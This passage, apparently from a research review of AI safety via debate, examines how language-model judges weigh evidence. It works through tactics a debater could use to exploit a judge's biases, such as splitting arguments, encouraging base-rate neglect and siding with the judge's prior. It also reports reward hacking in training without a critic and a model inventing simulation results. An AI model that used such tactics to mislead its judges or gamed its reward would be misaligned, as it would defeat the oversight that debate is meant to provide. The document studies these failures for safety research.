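The other six questions tested preferences, and on these the trend was the opposite. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of them, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. In one question, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a further $500 and a coin flip for $1,000. In a paired version, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 and a coin flip that loses either $1,000 or nothing. Both versions offer $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, yet most people take the certain sum in the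 first and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback passes on human preferences, while more data and computing capacity help with the statistics, but they did not test either idea.

The questions about beliefs are famous, so a larger model may remember more of the answers. The forecasting task in the same paper avoids this problem because it used freshly simulated series. The large models' forecasts were nearly right one step ahead, but five steps ahead they too treated changes as more lasting than they were. Telling them what kind of process had produced the numbers made even their one-step forecasts worse. On the questions about beliefs, an instruction to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by only 3.3 percentage points. All 12 models tested in the paper are now old.

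### What reasoning changes

*From Prompts to Posteriors* gives a cleaner test because it runs the same models with their reasoning mode on and off. In its protein task, a model had to identify which of eight invented classes a protein belonged to. It chose among six experiments, saw each result and then gave a probability for every class. The prompt stated the prior and all the distributions, so the correct posterior was known.

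In the other task, twenty questions, the model had to identify an animal. Nobody can state the exact probability that the answer to "Does it swim?" is yes for a given animal, so the researchers used the model's own estimates as the likelihoods.

Without reasoning, all five open models strayed far from the correct posteriors in both tasks after only a few pieces of evidence. By the end, they gave the truth at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. In the paper's small example with four classes and equal priors, one measurement left only two plausible classes and favoured the first by about 29 to 1, which is almost exactly as strong as the evidence from Edwards's twelve chips. Gemma 4 31B gave the first class 64% when the correct answer was 97%, which corresponds to a c of about 0.17. It ranked the classes correctly but misjudged their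 probabilities, a typical failure for the stronger models.

With reasoning on, Gemma calculated each likelihood, applied Bayes' rule and answered 97%. The three models that have a reasoning mode came close to the exact posterior however many results they had seen. Their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes, or answers cut short when the reasoning budget ran out. The models also typically rechecked a correct answer for thousands of tokens. Reasoning helped less in twenty questions, where Gemma, the best model, stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions.

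A harder protein task had no formula for the posterior, so solving it required a simulation. The table shows what Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in one example.

| Protein class | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

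With reasoning alone, Gemini described the simulation the problem needed, which it could not run, and reported invented results. When the prompt forbade simulation, it gave zero probability to two classes whose correct combined probability was 42%. This error is especially harmful because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. With code, Gemini wrote a correct program, and all its answers were within about one percentage point of the correct ones. Gemma did not invent a simulation on the same kind of problem, so not all reasoning models fail this way. But Gemini's failure shows that a judge's written working can follow Bayes' rule step by step and still use made-up numbers.

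### Combining evidence and gathering it

Reasoning seems to help mostly with combining evidence. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated this from gathering evidence, using a game played by 50 people and a wide range of models. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and green otherwise, while the others showed each color half the time. Players pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in each round, and then guessed which one was biased. Each red multiplies the odds that a button is the biased one, relative to any other button, by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each green divides them by 5.

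Guiomar and colleagues compared each player's guess with the best possible guess from the same presses to measure how much the player lost by combining evidence badly. To measure the loss from gathering evidence badly, they then compared that best guess with the performance of a near-optimal player that chose its own presses.

People found the biased button in about 61% of games, about as often as the best model, GPT-5 mini, and the top quarter of people did about 7 percentage points better. Extended reasoning greatly reduced the models' losses from combining evidence badly, and the best reasoning models combined evidence as well as people or better. Extended reasoning did little to improve the models' choice of buttons, and skilled people were still clearly better at choosing them.

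The paper also estimates how each player's memory of the evidence developed. For any two buttons,

new log-odds = (1 − β) × old log-odds + log likelihood ratio

so 1 − β does the work of the prior weight d (this β is different again from those in earlier sections). The best models had a β close to zero. Weaker ones either forgot early evidence, like a person with a d below 1, or clung to it, which means a d above 1, an error rare in people. In one game with little reasoning, the open model gpt-oss-20b kept favouring an early leader after the evidence had swung to another button. With more reasoning, it switched.

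Debaters gather most of the information for a debate judge, but the judge in a consultancy has to ask the questions. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B, an older model without a reasoning mode, did this badly. It asked the most informative question available 30% of the time when it had to identify a hidden circuit, and 0.2% of the time in a task about a user's taste in films.

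### Consistency within and across conversations

Suppose someone gives a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election and anyone else a 55% chance. They should then be willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a Democrat wins, and 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 if anyone else wins. If they buy both, they spend $1.05 and get back $1 whoever wins. Philosophers call a guaranteed loss like this a Dutch book, and it is possible only if the probabilities are inconsistent.

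Gemini 2.5 Pro gave those two figures when *From Prompts to Posteriors* asked for them in separate conversations. It also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass on a given date, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. The researchers tested three models on 30 groups of related forecasts. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, more than half of the groups were open to a Dutch book for almost every model and question type. Within one conversation, this fell to 10% of groups for Gemini and a single group for Gemma.

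These rates count any discrepancy, however small, and the models' answers varied randomly between runs, so noise explains some of the violations. The researchers also wrongly counted at least one violation. Qwen 2.5 gave 70% to courts "blocking" a postal rule and 60% to courts "striking it down", which the researchers treated as the same event, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

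The ability to see earlier answers also affects the most direct comparison between a reasoning model and people. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) used data from 553 Americans who had each given 78 probabilities about the 2020 election, such as the chance that Biden would win Ohio and Missouri. GPT-5 answered the same questions once for each person, with a prompt that described the person's age, gender, education and state.

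| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 100% when adding Trump's and Biden's chances in a state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
| "A and B" rated above A or above B | 58.5% of judgments | 18.8% |
| Share of these errors in which "A and B" was rated above both | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "A or B" rated below A or below B | 57.5% of judgments | 18.7% |

GPT-5 was far more consistent, but the first row overstates its consistency. The six questions about single states came first, and the model could see its seven most recent answers. If it had already given Biden 40% in Ohio, it only had to subtract from 100 to answer for Trump. People also had the matching questions in one block, so the comparison is fair in that respect, and they still missed by 25 points. But the result does not show that GPT-5 would give matching answers in separate conversations.

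The "and" and "or" errors are harder to explain away. Nearly a fifth of GPT-5's answers broke a rule that can be applied without any data, that two things can't both happen more often than one of them does. GPT-5's training data also included the election results, but it evidently did not just repeat them, because it rated Trump about 10 points above Biden in Georgia, which Biden won.

A judge is more likely to give contradictory scores if it grades each answer in a separate conversation than if it compares them in one. Seeing the answers together lets the judge make its scores consistent, but consistent scores can still be inaccurate.

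### From a probability to a verdict

A judge also has to act on its beliefs. When approving a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one, as it can in training, the judge should demand more than a 50% chance that the answer is right. If p is that chance, approving has the lower expected cost only when

p > cost of a wrong approval / (cost of a wrong approval + cost of a wrong rejection)

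With costs of 8 and 2, the threshold is 80%.

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both steps in some of the newest models tested so far. Each model saw a table of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, then estimated the probability of the outcome for a new case. In separate conversations, it chose a label for the new case under nine different pairs of costs. With at most one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors at either step when they reasoned before answering.

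Errors returned with three and five features, mostly in the probabilities. Some of them may come from the scoring. The outcome in the tables depended only on how many features a case had, but the prompt omitted this. A model that looked up past cases with exactly the same features would have lost marks for a reasonable choice. When Sun and colleagues scored the answers by exact matches instead, the losses shrank.

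Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 chose the action with the lower expected loss only 87% to 90% of the time, even when the prompt supplied the probability. With a medium amount of reasoning, it chose that action reliably. A judge that answers without reasoning can therefore estimate the probability well and still return the wrong verdict, particularly when one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

Sun and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on a small model, Qwen3-8B, to test whether training it to give better probabilities would also improve its decisions, and vice versa. Rewards for accurate probabilities improved its probabilities, but helped its decisions much less when it made them in a separate conversation. Rewards for good decisions improved its decisions but barely changed its probabilities, which suggests that the model had learned a shortcut. Rewarding both improved both,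 and the results were similar for a Llama model of the same size. So a judge trained only to reach correct verdicts may still report unreliable confidence levels.

### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that a model can learn more about updating from a good reasoner's guesses than from the right answers. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights, which differed in departure time, duration, stops and price, and then learned which one a simulated user preferred. The user's tastes stayed the same, so each choice was evidence about the next.

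A Bayesian assistant program started with equal probabilities for all 624 possible sets of tastes and updated them exactly. It was right about new flights 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. People improved from 39% to 47%. None of the eight language models got past 58%, and most hardly improved after the first round. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor 30 rounds instead of five helped them meaningfully. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes untrained models as falling back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

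Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on examples of the task. In one version the examples showed an assistant that always recommended the flight the user wanted, and in the other they showed the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes. The table gives accuracy after one round and after five.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
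|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% / 37% | 50% / 61% | 57% / 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% / 38% | 48% / 62% | 57% / 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% / 37% | 43% / 53% | 55% / 68% |

The likely reason is that the right answer in an early round depends on tastes that nobody could yet have inferred, so a model that imitates it learns to be confident without good reason. The Bayesian's guess reflects what the evidence so far supports, so the model can learn how much to update on each new choice. Qiu and colleagues report that the skill carried over to hotel recommendations and to shopping for real products, where an exact Bayesian calculation would be hard to set up.

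*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of these trained models, mainly Gemma. The version trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian assistant on 84% of recommendations, compared with 69% for the version trained on right answers. Reordering the first four rounds made no significant difference to either, so neither showed the order effects common in other models.

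The researchers used probes to read each model's beliefs about the user from its activations, then calculated the best flight exactly from those beliefs. For the model trained on Bayesian guesses, this raised agreement only from 84% to 86%, so most of its remaining errors came from the beliefs themselves rather than from how it used them. For the other model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so its activations contained useful information that it did not fully use.

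The researchers also overwrote part of each model's activations with the pattern for a particular taste, such as a liking for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should. The model trained on Bayesian guesses passed 77% of the time, while the other model passed 52% of the time, close to chance. Copying the first model's beliefs into the second raised the second's score to only 61%, which suggests that the two models also differ in how they turn beliefs into choices.

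Most labelled data for judges records which answer was right, so it is closer to the weaker kind of training here. Replacing it would require a teacher that can calculate how convincing the evidence should have been, and no such program exists for arguments. Another language model is a poor substitute. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Llama-3.1-70B was bad at the tasks, but models imitated its conversations more closely than any Bayesian teacher's because it was the most predictable teacher.

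### Evidence without stated numbers

The main limit on this progress seems to be in tasks where the model must estimate likelihoods itself. The protein task states the distributions, so a reasoning model can compute the posterior as it would do any other arithmetic. The flight task states no likelihoods, so the model must decide what a user's choice of a more expensive, faster flight indicates about their preferences. Step-by-step prompting did not help there, perhaps partly because the models were older and had no reasoning mode. A judge reading a debate faces something closer to the flight task, because it must decide how much more probable a quotation or rebuttal would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

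Training can teach a model how much weight to give evidence described in words when the right answers are known. Sun and colleagues included a task that used clinical notes written in ordinary prose about simulated patients, whose probability of infection was known exactly. Rewarding Qwen for accurate probabilities improved its estimates on this task too. But all the notes came from one model of respiratory disease, and a judge may have to assess debates on subjects as different as contract law and surgery.

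Forecasting contests cover a much wider range of evidence and don't supply the likelihoods. The platform Metaculus, for example, compares bots with professional forecasters. Results from such contests are a useful sign of how well AI systems weigh evidence expressed in words.

This evidence is only indirect, though, because a bot can improve by searching better, knowing more or averaging many attempts, without weighing any single report more accurately. Matching professionals also doesn't make a bot's c equal to 1. And forecasters seldom get all their sources from two opponents who are each trying to win.

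Better arithmetic could even make a judge worse if the judge exaggerates how strong arguments are, because it would no longer offset the exaggeration by updating too little. To test whether this happens in practice, researchers could record a judge's probability after each speech, with its reasoning mode on and then off, and compare both sets of updates with the right answers.

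## Which of these errors could a debater turn into a wrong verdict?

A debater can exploit a judge's error only if the error can change which side wins, not just how confident the judge is. The debater must also be able to trigger the error, for example by how they choose or present arguments, and the opponent must be unable to cancel it. Conservatism seldom changes the winner. Base-rate neglect and misjudging the strength of arguments can both change it, although a good opponent can often limit the damage. Confirmation bias helps whichever side the judge already favours.

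Carro and colleagues call exploiting a judge's biases "judge hacking." Irving and colleagues left open whether debate would work on moral questions where the judge is biased. The debates below are invented examples with illustrative numbers. They use formulas that describe errors in stated probabilities, and real judges of arguments may not follow those formulas.

Recall that a judge with evidence weight c and prior weight d picks a claim when

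c × (log likelihood ratio of all the evidence) + d × (log prior odds) > 0

### Updating too little

With even priors, the second term is zero. Multiplying the first term by any positive c can't change its sign, so a judge that underweights all evidence equally always picks the same side as a correct judge. In Edwards's twelve-chip problem, a c of 0.32 lowers the probability of the mostly red urn from 97% to 75%, so the judge still picks that urn.

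The lost confidence matters if the debaters' rewards depend on it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a game in which each debater's reward is the distance between its opponent's answer and the judge's final belief, minus the distance between its own answer and that belief. If one debater says the urn is certainly the mostly red one and the other says it certainly isn't, the first earns 0.93 from a correct judge and 0.50 from the conservative one. The second loses the same amounts, so a wrong answer loses about half as much with a conservative judge.

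Low confidence can also change a verdict when the judge needs a probability above 50% to approve an answer. A judge with a threshold of 80% would reject an answer that deserves 97% but gets 75%. Low confidence also makes it easier for noise to change the verdict. If random error with a standard deviation of 1 is added to the log-odds after the judge has weighed the evidence, a correct judge would pick the wrong urn about once in 3,000 debates, and the conservative judge about once in seven.

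Conservatism can also reverse a verdict when priors are uneven, as in the urn problem with a 10% prior, but only if the judge underweights the evidence more than the prior. Suppose the right answer has a prior of 10% and the evidence for it has a likelihood ratio of 20, so the correct posterior is 69%. A judge that underweights only the evidence (c = 0.5, d = 1) gives it 33% and picks the wrong answer, but a judge that underweights both equally (c = d = 0.5) gives it 60% and picks the right one.

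In the experiments with sequential evidence that Benjamin reviewed, people underweighted the evidence (average weight 0.53) more than the prior (0.88). If a judge with those weights gave an answer a 10% prior, a single update would need a likelihood ratio of about 38 to bring the judge over to that answer, while a judge following Bayes' rule would need 9. This helps whichever debater defends the more common answer, but that debater can't make the effect larger, and could use it deliberately only by choosing which answer to defend.

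These results depend on the formula for conservatism. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies a single sender who tries to persuade a receiver over several rounds. It uses a different formula, under which the sender gains by spreading the persuasion out.

A similar judge can also make mistakes in a debate with even priors. Suppose that after each speech the judge moves halfway from its current belief to the belief that all the evidence so far supports. Alice's argument has a ratio of 9, which justifies 90%, so the judge moves from 50% to 70%. Bob replies with an argument whose ratio is 12. The evidence now supports only 43% for Alice's answer, but the judge stops at 56% and Alice wins. Another round with no new evidence would bring the judge to just under 50%, so Bob's best remedy is to extend the debate.

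### Neglecting the base rate

Base-rate neglect can reverse a verdict even when the judge weighs the evidence correctly. If a claim has a prior of 10% and the evidence for it has a likelihood ratio of 4, the correct posterior is 31%. A judge with a d of 0.4 would put it at 62%.

For this prior, a judge with a c of 1 and a d of 0.4 gets the verdict wrong whenever the ratio is between 2.4 and 9, because evidence of that strength convinces this judge but would not convince a correct one. Outside that range, the two judges reach the same verdict. If the judge also underweights the evidence, that error offsets the first. With a c of 0.7, the range shrinks to between 3.5 and 9, and with a c of 0.4 it disappears.

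Such a judge can do worse with evidence than without it. Suppose the evidence appears for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A judge that always rejected the claim would be right 90% of the time. The judge with a d of 0.4 accepts the claim whenever the evidence appears, and is right only 80% of the time. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) proves that persuasion can't leave a receiver worse off on average if the receiver's bias follows a simple linear formula, but that guarantee evidently doesn't extend to base-rate neglect.

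A debater defending the less common answer can encourage the judge to neglect the base rate by keeping attention on the details of the case. GPT-4o and other models almost ignored a stated base rate when the evidence was a vivid description of a person, with a weight on the prior (d) of about 0.1. If they gave the evidence its correct weight (c = 1), a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 would have been enough to move them from a 10% prior to just above 50%.

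A longer debate may also help that debater. If a judge discounts its previous belief after every speech, its prior loses weight even when the speeches contain no evidence. With a d of 0.8 per speech, the prior's weight falls to 0.41 after four speeches. However, the debater's own early arguments also lose weight.

The opponent can counter this by stating the base rate and, since models have ignored stated figures, working through what it implies. For the example above, the opponent could say that of 100 such claims, 10 are true and 90 are false. The evidence would appear for 8 of the true ones and 18 of the false ones, so only 8 of the 26 claims with this evidence (31%) are true. These counts already include the base rate, so a judge that follows the calculation doesn't have to apply it separately.

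Stating the base rate works less well if the judge can't check it or the debaters disagree about which cases to count. It can also have too much effect. Suppose the judge already uses a 10% prior but underweights it, then treats the opponent's figure as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 9. Its answer falls from 62% to 16%, which makes the verdict right. But this judge would also reject a claim supported by evidence with a likelihood ratio of 15, giving it 41% when the correct answer is 62%. The debater with the more common answer could then win a case they should lose by repeating a true statistic.

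### Many weak arguments against one strong one

People overweight weak evidence and underweight strong evidence, at least when they see one signal at a time. In a debate, this could favour the side with more arguments over the side with better ones.

Suppose Alice has one argument with a likelihood ratio of 20, and Bob has five independent arguments with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each. Bob's arguments multiply to 7.6, so the correct probability for Alice's answer is 72%. Suppose the judge perceives the strength of each argument as the square root of its log likelihood ratio, and adds up the strengths for each side. Alice's argument counts as 1.73, and Bob's five count as 0.64 each, or 3.18 in total. The judge gives Alice's answer a probability of 19%, and Bob wins.

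The square root corresponds to setting β to 0.5 and k to 1 in the formula of Augenblick and colleagues. Because k multiplies both sides equally, it can't affect who wins when priors are even. If Alice's argument has a log ratio of S and each of Bob's has a log ratio of w, Bob wins when he has more than (S/w)^β arguments.

| β | Judge's probability for Alice's answer | Weak arguments Bob needs to win |
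|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 72% | 8 |
| 0.76 (people's estimates from one card) | 45% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 3 |

Bob can also start with a single argument and split it. If the argument has a ratio of 7.6 and he can divide it into five equal, independent parts, a correct judge reaches the same belief either way, but the judge with a β of 0.5 gives the parts together more than twice the weight it would give the whole.

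It is uncertain whether people would fall for this tactic, which requires a judge to misperceive the strength of each argument separately and then add them up. Augenblick and colleagues found some evidence that people do misperceive strengths separately, in an experiment where participants saw one card but didn't know how informative it was. In one version, the card justified a belief of either about 50% or about 81%, with equal probability, so the correct answer was 66%. Participants would have answered about 65% if they combined the two possibilities before misperceiving the strength, and 64% if they misperceived each one first. Their average answer was 62%, closer to the second prediction. But they were judging a single card of uncertain strength rather than several pieces of evidence.

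When Augenblick and colleagues showed participants three cards at once, they gave the cards less weight than a single card that justified the same answer. This would work against Bob. Experience may partly explain the effect, because everyone saw the single cards first, but it agrees with the older finding that people pay too little attention to sample size. Five similar arguments might seem little stronger than one. Some language models make the opposite error and prefer the option with more supporting statements, so Bob's tactic may work better against them.

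A judge that averages arguments would also rate Bob's case lower if he added weak arguments to a good one, so the best tactic against one judge can lose before another. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* gives an example of how misjudging the receiver can backfire. If the receiver starts with a belief of 10% and acts at 50%, a sender who takes the receiver for a correct reasoner chooses messages that should raise that belief to 50% one time in five and lower it to 0% otherwise. But a receiver who moves only half as far as a correct one would stop at 30% and never act, so the sender would get nothing.

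During training, a debater can learn what works on a judge without knowing why, because it argues before the same judge many times and receives a reward whenever it wins. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) therefore predicts that, with current models and rules, trained debaters will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict what they can do.

Alice can rebut Bob's arguments one by one, although this takes up space. She can also ask the judge to consider them as a single case with a ratio of 7.6. The judge's square-root rule would then give her answer a probability of 58%, and she would win. Irving and colleagues suggest having one debater summarise all the evidence, which would help in the same way. Alice can also split her own argument. Five equally strong parts would raise the judge's probability for her answer from 19% to 67%, but she may be unable to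 split her evidence if it is a single decisive quotation.

### Choosing the side the judge favours

Confirmation bias is harder for a debater to trigger because it depends on what the judge already believes. Suppose a judge gives supporting evidence its full weight but halves the log ratio of anything that contradicts its current belief. The judge starts at 60% for Alice's answer. Alice speaks first, with an argument that has a ratio of 4, and Bob replies with one that has a ratio of 9. The correct probability for Alice's answer is now 40%, but the judge gives it 67%, so Alice wrongly wins. If the judge had started at 60% for Bob's answer, the same speeches would have left Alice's at 31% instead of the correct 23%, and Bob would have rightly won.

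The same debate can therefore have different winners before different judges. Bob would need a ratio above 36 to win before the first judge, but only one above 6 before a correct judge. Speaking first would help him. His argument would lower the judge's probability for Alice's answer from 60% to 33%, and the judge would then discount Alice's argument instead of his. With their original arguments, the debate would end at exactly 50%.

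Experiments on judging show the same kind of advantage for the favoured side. In three-member panels of similar models, Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of judges with an assigned true belief from 91% to 97%, and lowered that of judges with an assigned false belief from 11% to 4%. The experimenters chose the debaters' sides and didn't tell them what the judges believed. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that such results describe average debates, and don't show how judges would fare against debaters who looked for the claims most likely to mislead them.

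A debater that can choose its answer may pick the one the judge favours, as models often did on moral dilemmas when told about the judge. Assigning sides by coin toss prevents this, but competition between debaters may not. In the game analysed by Kovařík and Carey, debaters can give a probability as their answer. When the evidence is independent, the best answer for both is the belief the judge will hold after hearing each side's strongest arguments. Suppose those arguments cancel out and the correct probability is 50%, but the judge started with a mistaken prior of 80%. Both debaters then do best to answer 80%, and neither has a reason to correct the mistake.

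Debaters have some influence through framing even when their side is fixed. In the debates about supersonic flight, the rules required the honest debater to argue that supersonic aircraft exist, which contradicted what some judges believed. Without that rule, either debater could have started from something the judge accepted and left the disputed assumption unstated. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests whether various kinds of deliberately slanted rhetoric give one side an advantage.

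### What if both debaters use the same tactic?

The honest debater could exploit the judge's errors too. If both sides choose their evidence selectively, divide up their arguments and appeal to the judge's opinions, their advantages might cancel out.

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) make a version of this argument for juries in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*. In their idealised model of a civil trial, each side pays to produce evidence and presents only part of it. The jury has a biased prior and naively treats what it sees as a random sample, but it still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

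Edwards's urns help explain how competition could correct for selection. Suppose each debater draws 20 chips from the mostly red urn and shows the judge only the helpful ones. On average, the honest debater, who argues for that urn, finds 14 red chips and the opponent finds 6 blue ones, because evidence for the true answer is easier to find. A naive judge who counts all 20 displayed chips as random draws sees eight more red chips than blue and picks the right urn.

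Suppose instead that each debater may show only five chips. Both can usually find five that support their side, so the display is balanced and the judge learns nothing from it. The debaters' selective choices offset each other, but the honest debater also loses their advantage, and the verdict depends on the judge's prior. Real debates limit space in a similar way. A limit on speeches also prevents a debater facing a hostile judge from compensating with more evidence, whereas the parties in a trial can decide how much to spend.

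Farmer and Pecorino (2000), in *Does jury bias matter?*, found another limit to the result. When they let people decide whether to go to trial, strong jury priors tended to worsen the quality of the cases filed. Debaters in an experiment can't opt out, but they can sometimes choose which answers to defend, and a strong prior could discourage them from proposing a correct answer that the judge thinks is unlikely.

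Economists have a more general argument for competition. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a result from Milgrom and Roberts (1986) about games in which a receiver can verify what senders say. The receiver learns the truth if, whatever the truth is, at least one sender wants it known. A two-sided debate meets this condition when one answer is right, because the debater defending that answer wants the judge to know it is right. But the judge often can't verify what it reads, and the debaters may not have enough space to say everything relevant.

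Kovařík and Carey show how much space can matter even with a judge that makes no errors in weighing evidence. If the debate is long enough for one debater to reveal every relevant fact, that debater can ensure that the judge reaches the truth. If it is one fact too short, the judge can be completely wrong in the worst case. They describe two situations in which the dishonest side has the easier task:

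- A claim may be true only if many separate conditions all hold. The honest debater has to establish every one of them, while the opponent only has to avoid helping.
- An objection may seem fatal until someone answers it. For example, a debater could point out that a laboratory lost the original records of a trial, and the opponent could then have to show that a complete copy exists. If each objection takes several turns to answer, the dishonest debater can use up the debate by raising more of them.

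A judge's bias can make these inequalities worse or reduce them. A judge that overweights weak arguments gives each minor objection too much influence, and the honest debater may need more space to answer an objection than the opponent needed to raise it. But if the truth rests on many modest pieces of evidence and the falsehood on two impressive ones, a short debate favours the falsehood, and the same bias partly corrects for that.

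Developers could look for some of these problems by running each debate twice, reversing the speaking order the second time. Kovařík and Carey show that order makes no difference to the result if the arguments are independent and the judge weighs them correctly. They suggest treating a large order effect as a warning that the debate is probably not tracking the truth well. This check would catch a judge that forgets early speeches, but could miss one with a mistaken prior, which might favour the same wrong answer in both orders.

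## What do debate experiments show about swaying a judge?

Presentation can change who wins a debate, at least when people are the judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found that slanting one side's arguments moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points. Two studies of model judges found that criticism from an opponent can make a judge more reliable, though not every judge uses it. Judges in all three studies either chose the right answer or decided whether an answer was right, so the results bear more directly on judging than results from experiments that ask models for probabilities.

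### Slanted arguments about detective stories

Liu and colleagues used four short mysteries with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent person whom readers of the story had suspected most. Each side described the case, made its accusation and replied to the other. The judges read these six speeches but not the story.

The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and reply to appeal to one of four biases: anchoring on early information, overlooking fallacies, trusting jargon and preferring longer arguments. They left the other side's speeches unchanged. Each story had one plain debate and 16 slanted ones (four biases, two sides and two versions of each), for a total of 68 debates across all the stories.

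Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. To measure the effect of the slant, the researchers fitted the equation

log-odds of choosing the first speaker = α + β × X

where X is 1 if the slant favours the first speaker, −1 if it favours the second, and 0 in a plain debate. They estimated α at 0.448 and β at 0.366. With these values, the first speaker wins 69.3% of the time when the slant is in its favour and 52.0% when the slant is against it. Half of that difference is the 8.6-point shift, which has a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2.

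The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was significant on its own, because only 72 to 76 people saw each type. The study found no evidence that one type worked better than another.

The plain debates complicate this result. People chose the first speaker in 70.8% of plain debates, 66.9% of those slanted toward the first speaker, and 49.7% of those slanted toward the second. If these figures are accurate, the slant helped only the second speaker. But only 72 people judged a plain debate, so the 70.8% could easily be off by ten points.

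Judges reached the right verdict about 51% of the time in both plain and slanted debates. The slant did not change accuracy because it favoured the culprit's accuser as often as the other side. Accuracy would presumably fall if only dishonest debaters slanted their arguments, but it had little room to fall here because it was already near chance in plain debates. It may have been that low partly because each debate used the most plausible innocent suspect.

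People were poor at noticing the slant. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read a slanted debate reported some bias, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly named the slanted side. These judges had chosen that side less often than the others had (48% against 63%). Recognising the slant may have protected them, or rejecting a debater's case may have made them readier to call it biased. Neither experience of judging debates nor familiarity with the particular bias reliably protected people.

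### A filter that used model judges

Before showing the slanted debates to people, Liu and colleagues tried them on six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. They compared each model's verdict on a slanted debate with its verdict on the plain debate about the same story. A slanted debate passed if at least one model moved toward the slanted side and none moved away. Otherwise the researchers generated a new version.

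The debates that passed also swayed people, so people and models seem to share some susceptibility. But the study does not measure how susceptible models are. Of the 384 model verdicts on the 64 slanted debates, 97 differed from the verdict on the plain debate, and the filter guaranteed at least 64 of these changes. Some of the changes may also be random, because each model gave only one verdict per debate.

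The study also can't show whether models are good at predicting what sways people, because the researchers never showed people the rejected versions, which might have worked just as well. They planned to compare human and model verdicts and collected the data, but left the comparison out of their analysis.

### Did speaking first help?

Speaking order seems to have mattered more than the slant. People were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% against 32%.

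However, the researchers never ran the same story in both orders. The debater who accused the culprit always spoke first in two of the stories and always spoke second in the other two. Judges who explained their verdicts were right 72% and 66% of the time in the first pair of stories, and 51% and 29% of the time in the second. The first pair may have been easier to judge. The six models' results are slight evidence against that explanation, since in the plain debates they were right 5 times out of 12 on the first pair and 8 times out of 12 on the second. But the models may find different stories hard than those judges did, and four stories are too few to separate the effect of order from the effect of the story.

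### Training with and without an opponent

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash against a judge on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

In the version without an opponent, the model solved a problem and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the judge decided. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts that favoured the solution, and the critic received the rest.

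Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores without doing the task well. The researchers measured the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 if they always match and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation fell steadily, even though the judge stayed the same and only the solutions changed.

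With a critic, the correlation held steady for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic, and a model trained on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is modest, and the researchers consider the stability more important. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't stop training in time.

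They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts then deteriorated faster, but debate still helped. Letting the solver reply to the critic helped further, making the solver almost as accurate as one trained with the stronger judge and a single critique. The extra round did not help with the stronger judge.

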